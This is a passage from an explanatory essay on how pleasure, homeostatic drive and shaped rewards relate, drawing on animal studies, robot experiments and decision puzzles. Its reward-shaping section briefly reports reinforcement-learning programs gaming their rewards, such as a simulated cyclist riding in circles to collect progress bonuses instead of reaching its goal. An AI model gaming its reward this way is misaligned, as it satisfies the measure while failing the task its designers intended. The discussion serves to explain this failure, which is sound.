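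However, an overestimate cannot explain why the full mice ate sugar. At the setpoint D is zero, so any change the animal expects from a food can only raise it. A full animal should expect a bite that tastes like one unit of energy to raise D by 1, and a bite that tastes like three units to raise it by 9, so the richest desserts should be the easiest to refuse. Overestimating a food should even end the meal early. If an animal mistakes one unit of food for three, it should stop when it is still about 1.5 units short of the setpoint, because it expects the next bite to take it equally far past.

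### A bonus for every bite

Keramati and Gutkin handle overeating by adding a term, T, which is zero for ordinary food and positive for very palatable food:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

There is evidence that the pull of palatable food does not depend on the body's need for energy. For example, stimulating opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, makes animals eat more high-fat food. Drugs that act on dopamine receptors can cause overeating long after the body has enough energy.

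In the simulation, agents started 50 units below their setpoint and had access to either ordinary food or palatable food with the same nutritional content. Those with ordinary food settled at the setpoint, while those with palatable food ate more and settled above it. A third group had access to both foods, preferred the palatable one and also settled above the setpoint.

To see why, suppose D is the squared deviation from the setpoint, each bite supplies one unit of energy, T is 4, and the agent considers only its next bite.

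| Energy level before the bite | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 below the setpoint | 19 | 23 |
| 1 below | 1 | 5 |
| At the setpoint | −1 | 3 |
| 1 above | −3 | 1 |
| 2 above | −5 | −1 |

Without the bonus, the agent stops at the setpoint. With it, the agent stops two units above.

The table also fits the Cologne finding that blocking the opiate pathway changed the behaviour of full mice only. In the table, removing the bonus stops an agent at its setpoint from eating, while an agent 10 units short eats either way. This does not prove that mice have a fixed bonus, since the same pattern would appear if the pathway were active only in full animals.

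The agent with the bonus maximises a single coherent quantity, but that quantity is no longer nourishment. Suppose the agent starts at the setpoint and each possible meal scores 4 points per bite minus the final squared deviation. No bites score 0, one bite scores 3, two score 4 and three score 3, so the agent takes two. A vet would call those two bites a mistake, but they are the best meal by the agent's own ranking.

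Keramati and Gutkin show that, when D is a squared deviation, the bonus affects each decision to eat exactly as if the setpoint were higher by T/(2K), here 2 units, or as if the agent underestimated its energy level by the same amount. Someone who can only count bites therefore cannot tell whether an animal enjoys the taste, has a raised setpoint or misjudges how full it is. More nutritious bites also lead to less overshoot, because the agent earns the bonus per bite, so doubling the energy in each bite halves the shift in the apparent setpoint.

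The bonus stops being equivalent to a raised setpoint once the agent can burn energy. Suppose an agent with the bonus takes one bite at its setpoint and then burns the energy off. It gains 3 from the bite and 1 from returning to the setpoint, for a total of 4 each round. An agent whose setpoint is two units higher also gains 3 from the bite, but it loses 3 when it burns the energy off, so it gains nothing overall. Only the agent with the bonus has a reason to exercise so that it can eat again. An experimenter could test for this difference by checking whether overfed animals will work to burn energy so that they can eat more dessert.

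### Pleasure as an advance

Engineers who train programs by reward often add extra rewards to guide a program towards its task, a practice called reward shaping. A well-known problem is that the program sometimes learns to collect the extra rewards repeatedly instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem.

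Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a bicycle example to show how rewarding progress can backfire. The rider loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider can go back and forth for ever, gaining 1 point per round. If the rider does not discount later rewards, this is better than reaching the goal. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

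The remedy is to give every situation s a number, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and there is no discounting, the rider still gains 3 for a step forward but has to give back 3 for a step away. A round trip costs 2, just as it did before the designer interfered.

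The general result follows from adding up the bonuses over time:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The bonuses therefore change the total for every policy by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy remains the best. If γ is below 1, this requires the potentials to stay bounded. Without discounting, the task has to end in a state whose potential is zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

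The palatability bonus T does not have this safe form, because the agent keeps it after every bite. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple bonuses with no such guarantee. A bonus that would ruin an agent in one environment may be harmless in another, and evolution might also have produced a bonus that lacks the guarantee but does no harm in practice.

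Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that pleasure in food works like the safe kind of bonus. He starts from neuroscientists' distinction between liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure a food gives, which researchers gauge in animals from movements of the mouth and face. Wanting is the food's pull on behaviour, and it depends heavily on dopamine. The animal's survival depends on the food's nutritional value, which the gut takes a long time to register. Dayan suggests that liking, which he compares to a loan, provides an early guess at this value that later signals from the gut can cancel.

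In the formula, the potential rises when the food enters the mouth and returns to zero on digestion, when the food's actual worth becomes known. Suppose a food tastes as if it were worth 1 and really is worth 1. The animal receives 1 at the first taste. On digestion it loses that 1 but receives 1 for the nourishment, for a net gain of 1. With a sweetener that tastes the same but provides no nourishment, the animal receives 1 at the first taste and loses it on digestion, for a net gain of 0.

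Such an arrangement is meant to speed up learning. In Dayan's first simulation, a morsel of food turned up on 30 percent of trials, and its value of 1 arrived only at the tenth step, so the expected value at the start of a trial was 0.3. An ordinary learning program took a long time to learn this, because it had to pass the value back one step at a time from an event that usually did not happen. It learned much faster when it received an advance of the right size that lasted until digestion. Dayan also tried an advance that faded too soon. The learned value rose quickly, dipped between roughly the 200th and 400th trials, and then recovered to the same correct value.

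He then simulated three flavours in which sweetness and nourishment did not always match.

| Flavour | Advance from taste | Nourishment | Early in training | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Little value | High value |
| Very sweet, no nourishment | 2 | 0 | Attractive at once | No value |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | 1 | Attractive at once | Moderate value |

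Dayan knew of no experiment with this design, so he presents the results as predictions. They give the clearest contrast with the palatability bonus. With a bonus, an animal should go on choosing the sweet, empty flavour indefinitely. If the pleasure is instead an advance, it would be real but not a second goal, so the animal should choose the flavour at first and then lose interest.

The animal might not need a separate reward for taste. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with suitable value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives these bonuses. An animal born expecting sweet things to be good could therefore learn in the same way as one born enjoying them. Dayan accepts the mathematics but prefers a separate reward because the brain seems to process taste separately from the learning that follows.

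He goes on to suggest that nourishment, too, is only a provisional account of the goal. Nothing outside an animal rewards it for glucose. Evolution built the mechanisms that treat some states of the body as better than others, so perhaps all reward comes from changes in a potential that represents something like expected lifetime. Taken literally, this would leave the animal no reason to prefer one policy to another, because by the theorem every policy earns the same total if every reward is a difference in potential of the safe form.

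Keramati and Gutkin's reward avoids the difficulty, because it has no γ in front of the later drive. Use −D as the potential, write D for the drive now and D′ for the drive one step later, and their reward splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The bracket (D − γD′) is the safe bonus, which has no effect on the best policy. The other part is a small penalty at every step for being away from the setpoint, and only this part makes one policy better than another. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is a tenth of the drive. So even in a model where reward comes entirely from relieving needs, later steps cancel most of each reward. They don't cancel the penalty, and without it the agent would not be pursuing anything.

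### When the mouth and the gut disagree

To find out which account fits real animals, experimenters have to separate taste from nourishment. According to Dayan, one popular method is an "electronic oesophagus". The animal licks one liquid, and with each lick a catheter delivers another liquid into its stomach. An experimenter can then pair a neutral flavour with sugar in the stomach, or a sweet flavour with plain water.

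Dayan concludes from a large body of this work that taste and other immediate sensations govern liking, while what the gut detects governs how much animals consume in the long run. Two papers that Keramati and Gutkin cite support this conclusion. De Araujo and colleagues reported in 2008 that food can be rewarding even without signals from taste receptors, and Beeler and colleagues reported in 2012 that taste without nutrition does not keep a food reinforcing. These findings resemble the first two rows of Dayan's table. They are evidence against explaining the appeal of sweetness entirely by a permanent bonus, because such a bonus should keep its effect when the calories are removed.

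They also count against an estimate that never changes. Keramati and Gutkin, however, say that an animal may update its estimates until they match the true value of the food. The updated estimate and the repaid advance then eventually lead to the same choices, but they may differ in what the animal enjoys. If pleasure is the estimate, a sweetener should gradually stop tasting good, whereas if pleasure is an advance, the sweetener can taste as good as ever while the animal loses its motivation to get it.

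The evidence on this point mostly favours the advance. Dayan reports that researchers once expected animals to register a new taste's nutritional value entirely through changes in how much they liked it, but liking turned out to change much less than wanting. Illness is an exception, since an animal that gets sick after eating a food can come to dislike its taste, even if the food did not cause the illness. Dayan's simulations leave this out because they keep the advance fixed, but he notes that occasional changes to it would not affect the values the animal eventually learns.

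McFarland's thirsty animals seem to be an exception, because they did not learn to use the yellow key when it delivered water to their stomachs. They may have given up before they could learn what the key did, since relief came some time after they pecked and they had no flavour to connect with it. Dayan's simulated learner was slow to value nutritious food without sweetness for a similar reason. If this is right, animals should learn to use the key if each peck also gives them a drop of some neutral flavour, or if training lasts much longer. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent would not learn however long training lasted, because its estimate for the tube stays at zero.

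Brain studies support the idea of separate signals for taste and nourishment but disagree about the pathways involved. In 2016 Tellez and colleagues reported that sugar and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, caused the same release of dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but had different effects in the dorsal striatum. Dayan takes the matching response in the ventral striatum as consistent with an advance based on taste, since the two taste alike. Later work by Tellez's group traced the value of sugar's calories through the right side of the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brain, and found a critical role only for dopamine in the dorsal striatum. But in 2020 Fernandes and colleagues traced much of the effect through the left side of the nerve to dopamine cells that presumably supply the ventral striatum, and found that activating this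 route could keep animals working hard.

Having two pathways does not show that an animal has two goals. If eating is rewarded before the food provides nourishment, the animal needs one signal for the early reward and another to offset it later, so it would have two pathways even if nourishment were its only goal. It matters more whether the early reward is actually offset, and there are reasons to think that it often is not.

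An animal has to work out which food nourished it. Dayan cites experiments in which animals received nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, and often linked the effects to the wrong pellet. A person who has a diet drink with a burger faces a harder version of the same problem. Her gut registers plenty of energy, but she gets no signal that it all came from the burger. She may therefore continue to value the drink for energy it didn't provide.

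The gut's signal about a food can also be misleading. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose at the same concentration, and the liver readily turns it into fat, which can help an animal that may go hungry later. Yet fructose apparently produces little of the gut signal that makes an animal want more. That signal is therefore an estimate of nourishment, as taste is, though probably a better one because it depends on the food's effects later in digestion.

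Keramati and Gutkin's bonus and Dayan's advance also lead to different views of overeating. With the bonus, easy access to delicious food is enough to push an animal above its setpoint, and Keramati and Gutkin speculate that a lasting overshoot could lead to obesity. Dayan thinks recent evidence does not support blaming the rise in overconsumption on clever combinations of sweetness, fat and texture. He puts more weight on what happens after swallowing, and cites, among others, a study in which taste did not determine how much dilute sugar solution mice drank in a day. A study of dilute sugar solution is a narrow basis for conclusions about modern food. The simulation with the bonus is also limited, because it shows that palatability could cause overeating without showing that it does.

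In the Cologne mice, the brain responded to the first drops of sugar, before the gut could have done much, so taste clearly matters for a dessert that lasts 30 minutes. This doesn't settle whether taste is rewarding in itself or only because it predicts nourishment. Offering full mice the same dessert every day for months would help. If taste is rewarding in itself, they should go on overeating. If it is rewarding only because it predicts nourishment, they should gradually eat less, provided that their guts register the surplus as worthless. If they kept eating because their guts registered sugar as valuable even when they were full, neither account of taste would explain the overeating.

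For an animal that eats one food at a time and meets it often, the evidence makes it reasonable to treat nourishment as the main goal and pleasure as an early estimate of it. This is less convincing for a person at a buffet. If the person never learns which dish caused which later effects, those effects can't correct the estimate, and pleasure becomes a second goal in practice, whatever its original purpose.

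### A robot with pleasure that served no need

Dayan, like Keramati and Gutkin, starts by connecting pleasure with usefulness. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had likewise argued in the 1970s that pleasure signals that a stimulus is good for the body. In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) instead built a robot with some pleasure that was unrelated to any need.

The robot was a small humanoid that walked around an arena two metres square. It had to maintain its energy by visiting red balls and its hydration by visiting green ones. Both deficits grew all the time. If each began at 20 and the robot consumed nothing, it would reach the fatal limit of 100 in three minutes and 20 seconds. The robot chose what to do by comparing the strengths of its hunger and thirst, each of which followed the rule

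motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × size of the ball in view)

A larger α made a visible ball more attractive to the robot, and α depended on a number that Lewis and Cañamero call a pleasure hormone. This number jumped when the robot began to satisfy a need, then fell back towards a background level with a half-life of 3.3 seconds. The hormone only changed how strongly the things in front of the robot attracted it. The robot did not learn from the hormone or plan to get it.

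In the experiment most relevant to pleasure without need, the robot also received 40 units of the hormone for consuming one of the two resources, whether or not this reduced its deficits. The arena had six food balls but only two drink balls, and a box in the middle hid some of them from view. Each condition had ten runs of up to six minutes. Lewis and Cañamero measured discomfort on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the robot was dead.

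| Extra pleasure | Deaths in ten runs | Mean discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 57.6 |
| From the scarce drink | 1 | 50.1 |
| From the plentiful food | 3 | 52.2 |

Extra pleasure from drink kept the robot drinking longer once it had found a green ball, so it began its next search with a larger reserve. Extra pleasure from food made its two deficits less equal but lower on average. The lower average surprised Lewis and Cañamero, because extra pleasure from something plentiful seemed likely to make the robot neglect what was scarce. They explain that the robot ate more at each visit, which left its thirst far greater than its hunger. When it finally found drink, it therefore stayed there longer before hunger took over again.

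There were too few deaths to provide strong evidence. If extra pleasure made no difference, a gap as large as four deaths against one would occur by chance in about three out of ten such comparisons. The discomfort scores are somewhat stronger evidence. In an easier arena with four balls of each kind, no robot died with or without extra pleasure from drink, but the extra pleasure lowered mean discomfort from 47.4 to 43.4.

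Another experiment shows that the benefit of pleasure depends on the amount. Lewis and Cañamero put all the food in one part of the arena and the drink in another, and ran the robot with α fixed at different levels, so that pleasure had no connection with need. At the lowest level, nine robots out of ten died because they left each resource too early. Two died at the middle level, and four died at the highest because they were too easily distracted by whatever they saw. When pleasure rose and fell with the satisfaction of needs, five died. Moderate pleasure unconnected to need therefore led to the best survival, though Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the version linked to need.

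The three accounts of taste don't cover the robot's case. Its extra pleasure was a separate mechanism that happened to make it better at staying alive. The pleasure was not an estimate of nourishment, a reward given in advance of it, or a goal the robot pursued. As Lewis and Cañamero acknowledge, the same mechanism would also attach the robot to a ball that was very pleasant to consume but contained no nourishment.

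They also caution that such pleasure is hard to judge from the outside. In an idealised version of their arena, a robot with extra pleasure from drink spends exactly as long searching as a robot without it, and consumes the same amounts of food and drink. It differs only in having lower deficits while it does so. An onlooker who could not read the robots' internal levels could not tell them apart, even though one was much closer to death.

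## How can an act that looks useless or harmful serve a longer-run goal?

The robot that took extra pleasure in drinking lingered at the water while its hunger grew. The delay looked wasteful, but it gave the robot a larger reserve for its next search. In many puzzling acts, the drawback is visible at once, while the benefit comes later or only on average. Such benefits arise in several unrelated ways. Each implies something about when the agent should stop, so an observer can check which of them, if any, applies.

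### Preparing for a need before it arrives

The rats that received alcohol every day after the same cue clearly learned to prepare for it. By the ninth day, the cue alone made them warmer than normal, which helped them only if alcohol followed. Keramati and Gutkin also describe how this response weakened after four sessions of the cue without alcohol. When the experimenters brought the alcohol back, the rats' temperature again moved further from normal.

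These results count against the simpler explanation that the rats had merely become less sensitive to alcohol. Lower sensitivity would not warm a rat that had received no alcohol, and it is hard to see why a few days of the cue without alcohol would reverse that loss of sensitivity.

The simulated agents also came to prefer warming, and their temperature drop shrank over time, much as the rats' had. Keramati and Gutkin built the warming action and its effects into the simulation, so it shows that the response is worth learning but not how a rat's body discovers it.

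Preparing for a need can be worthwhile even when the need often doesn't arise. Suppose that warming raises body temperature by 1 degree, alcohol lowers it by 1.5, the two effects overlap, and the harm is the square of the remaining deviation from normal. The harm is then 1 for warming without alcohol, 2.25 for alcohol without warming, and 0.25 for both together. If alcohol follows the cue with probability p, the average harm is 1 − 0.75p with warming and 2.25p without it, so warming is better whenever p is above one third. An animal that gets alcohol after half of the cues should therefore keep warming itself, though an observer who saw only the other half would think the warming was pointless and disruptive. We can recognise preparation because the act follows the cue, whatever the body needs at that moment, and fades once the cue no longer predicts anything.

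### Paying for information

An agent may also accept a loss to learn something. Suppose it has ten turns and a familiar option that gives 5 points a turn. An unfamiliar option gives either 10 points every turn, with probability 0.4, or nothing every turn. For a single turn the unfamiliar option is worse, because it gives only 4 points on average. But the agent needs to try it only once to learn which kind it is. If the option is good, the agent stays with it and collects 100 points. If not, the agent loses one turn, goes back to the familiar option and collects 45. The average is 67, compared with 50 for an agent that never experiments.

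The experiment fails in six cases out of ten, leaving the agent 5 points worse off than if it had stayed put. Those failures do not show that the agent chose badly, and an onlooker who saw one of them could not tell whether it was a sensible experiment or a mistake.

Varying the number of turns helps show whether an agent is trying the unfamiliar option for information. With N turns left, trying it once yields 7N − 3 points on average, while staying put yields 5N, so the trial is worth making with two turns left but not with one. An agent that wants information should therefore stop experimenting near the end, and it should not repeat a trial when it already knows the result. It should also lose interest in the trial if someone tells it the answer. With ten turns left, knowing the answer from the start would raise its average from 67 to 70, so it should be willing to give up as many as 3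 points for a reliable tip. If it still chooses the unfamiliar option after hearing that the option yields nothing, it is not doing so for the information and might simply like novelty.

### Gambling when the safe option is not enough

A forager needs 4 more units of food by dusk to survive the night. It can have 3 units for certain, or an even chance of 0 or 6. Both options average 3 units and the certain one looks prudent, but the forager can survive only by gambling, which works half the time.

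An agent that followed Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation would make the wrong choice here. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, and the forager is 4 units short, the certain meal lowers the drive from 16 to 1, for a reward of 15. The gamble gives a reward of either 0 or 12, for an average of 6. Keramati and Gutkin treat this caution as a merit of their model. In one of their simulations, an agent that starts at its setpoint can stay in either of two compartments with the same average energy supply, and it learns to prefer the less variable one. They explain that rare but severe deviations may threaten its life. That makes sense for an agent at its setpoint, but the forager at dusk will die unless it takes a risk. The equation doesn't account for this because the drive rises smoothly, with no level at which the animal dies.

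We can test this explanation by changing how much food the forager needs to survive. If it needs only 2 more units, the certain meal always saves it and the gamble saves it half the time, so it should switch to the certain meal. From about 1980 the biologist Thomas Caraco and his colleagues looked for such reversals in juncos, small North American songbirds, by offering them a choice between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds tended to choose the constant option when they were taking in enough energy to meet their needs and the variable one when they were not. Later experiments on other species gave mixed results, so the arithmetic is better supported than the claim that hungry animals generally follow it.

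### Binding oneself and threatening others

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he says later. When the song begins, he signals to them to release him, and they pull the ropes tighter. At that moment his earlier order seems to harm him, but it makes sense because he foresaw that his preferences would change. Binding oneself for this reason makes sense only if one expects a temptation and acts before it arrives.

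The economist Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to conflicts between people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that someone can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, provided that the other side knows about it. For example, a shopkeeper loses 40 items a year to thieves at $20 each, or $800 in all. She announces that she will take every thief to court, which costs her $500 each time. If thieves believe her and only one still steals an item, she loses $520 that year, $280 less than before, even though spending $500 over a $20 theft looks wasteful on its own.

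But an act is not necessarily rational just because it follows a good policy. Once a thief has struck, the threat has already failed to deter him, and the shopkeeper would save $500 by dropping the case. If thieves can work this out, they will not believe her threat. Often prosecuting is still worthwhile because it deters the next thief. To test whether a policy can justify an act without this later benefit, philosophers have designed cases in which the situation arises only once.

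The best-known example is the toxin puzzle, published by Gregory Kavka in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you receive the money hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind. The rules forbid using outside incentives, hypnotists or other devices to create the intention. But you can see tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do.

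*Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (Fumagalli, 2021) distinguishes the payoff over the whole problem from the payoff that remains at a given point. Drinking is part of the best course of action you can successfully plan, because if you planned to collect the money and then back out, you would not really intend to drink. By tomorrow afternoon, however, drinking brings only illness. The philosophers Fumagalli calls localists hold that an act must maximise the payoff still to come, so a rational agent cannot form the intention and does not get the million. Those he calls globalists judge the intention by the whole course of action and conclude that a rational agent can always form it. Fumagalli accepts the globalists' standard, but thinks that whether a rational agent can form the intention depends on how much control it has over its own intentions, and real people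 have only limited control.

Fumagalli's reply is fairly convincing about forming the intention but less so about drinking the toxin, because someone who already has the money gains nothing by drinking. This dispute matters less for explaining behaviour, though. If she drinks because she adopted a policy, and adopted the policy because it paid, then the policy explains the drinking even if drinking was a mistake. Ulysses avoids the problem because the ropes leave him no later choice. Fumagalli also treats temptation separately, because a tempted person's preferences change along the way, unlike the toxin drinker's.

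One could test whether the shopkeeper is acting on a policy of deterrence by looking at thefts that cannot affect her reputation. If she is, she should let the thief go when nobody has heard her threat and nobody will hear of the case. If she sues anyway, she may be following a rule she no longer questions, or she may be angry.

### Costly signals

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that some animals carry burdens, such as the peacock's tail, because the burden shows their quality. Suppose that a splendid tail brings in extra matings worth 10 points, but growing and carrying it takes away 6 points from a healthy bird and 14 from a sickly one. A healthy bird gains 4 points overall and a sickly one loses 4, so only healthy birds should have the tail, and females can rely on it as a sign of health.

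The signal in this example would be just as reliable if the tail did a healthy bird no harm and a sickly bird 14 units of harm, so the waste is not what keeps it honest. The harmfulness of an act is therefore poor evidence that the act is a signal. Better evidence would be that the same display harms weaker animals more, and that others change their behaviour when they see it. A sender that can switch the display off should also do so when no other animal is there to see it, though a peacock can only fold its tail and must still carry it.

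People also take risks to impress others. Rawn and Vohs (2011) consider evidence that people sometimes use self-control to drink heavily, smoke or overspend, because the risk of harm brings social acceptance. These acts look like failures of self-control, which they define as overriding or changing an unwanted response. But a teenager, for example, may have to suppress a strong urge to spit out her first mouthful of beer. A theory that she drinks on impulse has difficulty explaining this effort, since her impulse is to stop. If she is drinking to impress her friends, we would expect her not to force down beer when she is alone, unless she is practising for when she is with them.

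### Sticking with a chosen goal

People finish races despite bad injuries and stay in a queue when the next one is moving faster. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that much of this stubbornness may be useful. Commitment can appear before anyone has spent anything, so it can't all come from the sunk-cost effect, the usual explanation, in which people continue with a project to avoid losing the time or money they have put in. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended strongly to keep their goal when they learned the costs.

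Such firmness saves thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore restaurants and other recipes for the rest of the day, and can ask a housemate to pick up the pasta sheets. An earlier study by Holton's group found that people who were more committed to a goal were worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. As participants progressed towards their goal, they increasingly ignored news about other goals, even when they should have switched, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. Foraging animals do something similar when they leave a patch of food because its yield has fallen below a remembered average. This rule requires them to watch only the current patch's yield.

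Commitment may also protect a decision from temptation. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose the multiple is 1 per hour. In the morning, a takeaway worth 6 that is ten hours away has a present value of about 0.55, and a home-made lasagne worth 10 that is twelve hours away has a present value of about 0.77, so a person prefers the lasagne. At the door of the takeaway, with the lasagne still two hours away, the values are 6 and about 3.3. If she reconsiders there, she will buy the takeaway, but if she refuses to, she will get the dinner she preferred that morning.

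There is less evidence that chosen goals suppress temptation. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to identify a word for something that might distract them, such as "basketball". This is only weak evidence that a goal would help someone resist a real temptation, such as stopping at a takeaway.

If commitment serves these purposes, it should be strongest when there are many alternatives, information is hard to get, and the person expects temptation. Holton and colleagues list it as an open question whether people adjust their commitment in this way. If they do not, stubbornness may still be a good general habit, but we could not assume that a particular stubborn act was helping.

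Persisting with a goal for too long can do little harm. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) models people who judge a goal by its momentum, which combines progress so far with the rate of progress. This leads them to persist too long. But in simulations where a goal's prospects change gradually, the rule earns only a little less than the best strategy and is simpler. This defence does not cover goals that collapse suddenly.

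People can also persist without being committed. Holton and colleagues describe an experiment in which more apathetic people carried on too long with a sequence of actions because they failed to break it off at the right moment. An observer could mistake this for dedication. But if the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets, a committed person should drive to another one, whereas someone who has merely failed to stop has no reason to.

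### Pursuing a stand-in

A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks and knock it over as soon as it is finished. Holton and colleagues suggest that a chosen goal can generate its own reward, which keeps a person going when the real benefit is too distant or too vague to guide each step. For the child, the benefit may be practice. They take an adult example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for company or exercise but want to win once the game starts. A footballer can work out her next move from the goal of putting the ball in the net, but not from the goal of being healthy and having friends. She may then play on through an injury, which defeats the original purpose. If winning is only a stand-in for company and exercise, she should still give up the sport after a season that brings her neither, however many matches she won.

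In 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave a general argument for stand-ins of this kind. Let F be the score by which a designer judges an agent's whole life, and let r be the reward from which the agent learns. The designer wants

r* = the reward r that gives the highest expected F when this particular agent learns from r in the environments it is likely to meet

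The best reward always yields at least as much F as rewarding the agent directly for F, because that is one of the options. An agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power would already get as much F as possible when rewarded for F, so no other reward could improve on it. A limited agent may get more F from a reward for something else.

Suppose a program has ten turns and can look only two steps ahead. Each turn it can eat a crumb worth 1 point, or it can spend two turns reaching and opening a door with bread behind it worth 10 points a turn. If the designer rewards only food, the program compares two crumbs with no food, stays where it is, and ends with 10 points. Now suppose the designer, who places no value on open doors, adds a reward of 3 points for opening a door for the first time. The program chooses the door because 3 points is more than two crumbs, then finds the bread and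 eats for the remaining eight turns, ending with 80 points of food. A program that could look three steps ahead would have gone to the door without the bonus.

This curiosity bonus lacks the guarantee of a bonus calculated from potentials. In a building with hundreds of empty rooms, the program might keep opening doors until it starves. Whether the stand-in helps depends on the agent's limits and surroundings, and both effects can be tested. The benefit should shrink as the program's foresight grows. If we treat evolution as the designer and reproductive success as F, the argument gives a reason why animals might enjoy exploring or playing for its own sake, though it does not show that any particular pleasure arose this way.

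An agent that pursues a proxy for its real goal may also learn to satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a speculative forum post, proposes that inner conflict can prevent this. In its example, Alice wants to be successful but can only guide her actions by how successful she feels. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel less successful, and applies instead to a worse one that is sure to accept her. If she also wants a friend to think she is successful, guilt at looking like a loser may push her to apply to the prestigious one after all. The two inconsistent goals would then bring her closer to real success than the first would alone.

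One commenter objected that most people do cheat themselves this way quite a bit, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The author accepted the first point but said the puzzle was why people do not carry it to the point of death. The friend's opinion is also only a stand-in, which Alice could satisfy by pretending to have applied. A second measure protects her only if it is harder to fake than the first, or goes wrong in different circumstances. The idea is presented in the post as a hypothesis, not yet supported by a model or experiment.

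### Harmful means to personal ends

In the cases so far, the agent has mostly gained by some measure that an outsider would accept. Kopetz and Orehek (2015), in *When the End Justifies the Means*, go further and suggest that drug use, overeating, risky sex, self-harm and martyrdom, which most people see as failures of self-regulation, can be successes. On their account, these acts are means to a person's goals, and she may take them up when a goal becomes active even though they may harm her. Kopetz, Woerner and Briskin (2018), in *Another look at impulsivity*, extend the argument to acts that psychologists usually call impulsive, including adolescent risk-taking and choosing a small reward now over a larger one later.

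If someone overeats to feel better, she should be more likely to overeat when she feels bad and less likely to after something else has cheered her up. We would also expect her to switch if she found another remedy that worked as well. Kopetz and Orehek argue that such harmful behaviours show these signs of goal pursuit.

Baumeister and Scher's (1988) review, *Self-Defeating Behavior Patterns Among Normal Individuals*, partly supports the idea that a harmful act can serve another goal. For each of 12 categories of self-defeating behaviour, they asked whether people foresaw the harm and whether they wanted it. They found no clear evidence that ordinary people harm themselves because they want the harm. In some patterns, people accepted a harm they foresaw for the sake of something else. In others, they neither foresaw nor wanted the harm but chose a strategy that backfired.

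A strategy can aim at a goal and still backfire. A person can overeat to feel better and feel no better afterwards, just as a robot with an inaccurate model of its surroundings can shoot at a hologram to try to remove something blue. The claim that acts like overeating aim at relief therefore needs different evidence from the claim that they provide it.

Researchers have studied relief by prompting people on their phones, several times a day, to rate their mood. *Qualitative Feasibility and Usability Study of an Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Jansen, Derks and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 59 such studies of binge eating, which supports the view that mood gets worse before a binge. People generally felt worse at the first rating after a binge, but newer analyses that follow mood over time suggest a slight improvement.

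Kockler, Santangelo and Ebner-Priemer (2018), in *Investigating Binge Eating Using Ecological Momentary Assessment*, attribute the inconclusive results to infrequent ratings, which can miss quick changes in mood. That may be part of the explanation but cannot be all of it, because *Affective Trajectories of Binge Eating, Purging, and Exercise Among Sexual Minority Men* reports that negative mood rose before binges and fell afterwards in 195 participants, with surveys about two hours apart.

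Even a clear fall in negative mood after a binge would be hard to interpret. Very bad moods tend to pass, so people who binge when they feel worst are likely to feel better over the next few hours whatever they do. It would be useful to compare these episodes with times when the same people felt equally bad but did not binge.

The evidence on self-harm is at least as mixed. *A systematic review of the relationship between momentary emotional states* describes five studies of mood around episodes of self-injury, three of which found that negative mood rose beforehand and fell afterwards. In another study in the review, Houben and colleagues adjusted for how people had felt at the previous rating and found that after self-injury, negative mood rose by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and positive mood fell by about as much. They acknowledged that their sample was small and that they could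 have missed relief lasting only seconds or minutes.

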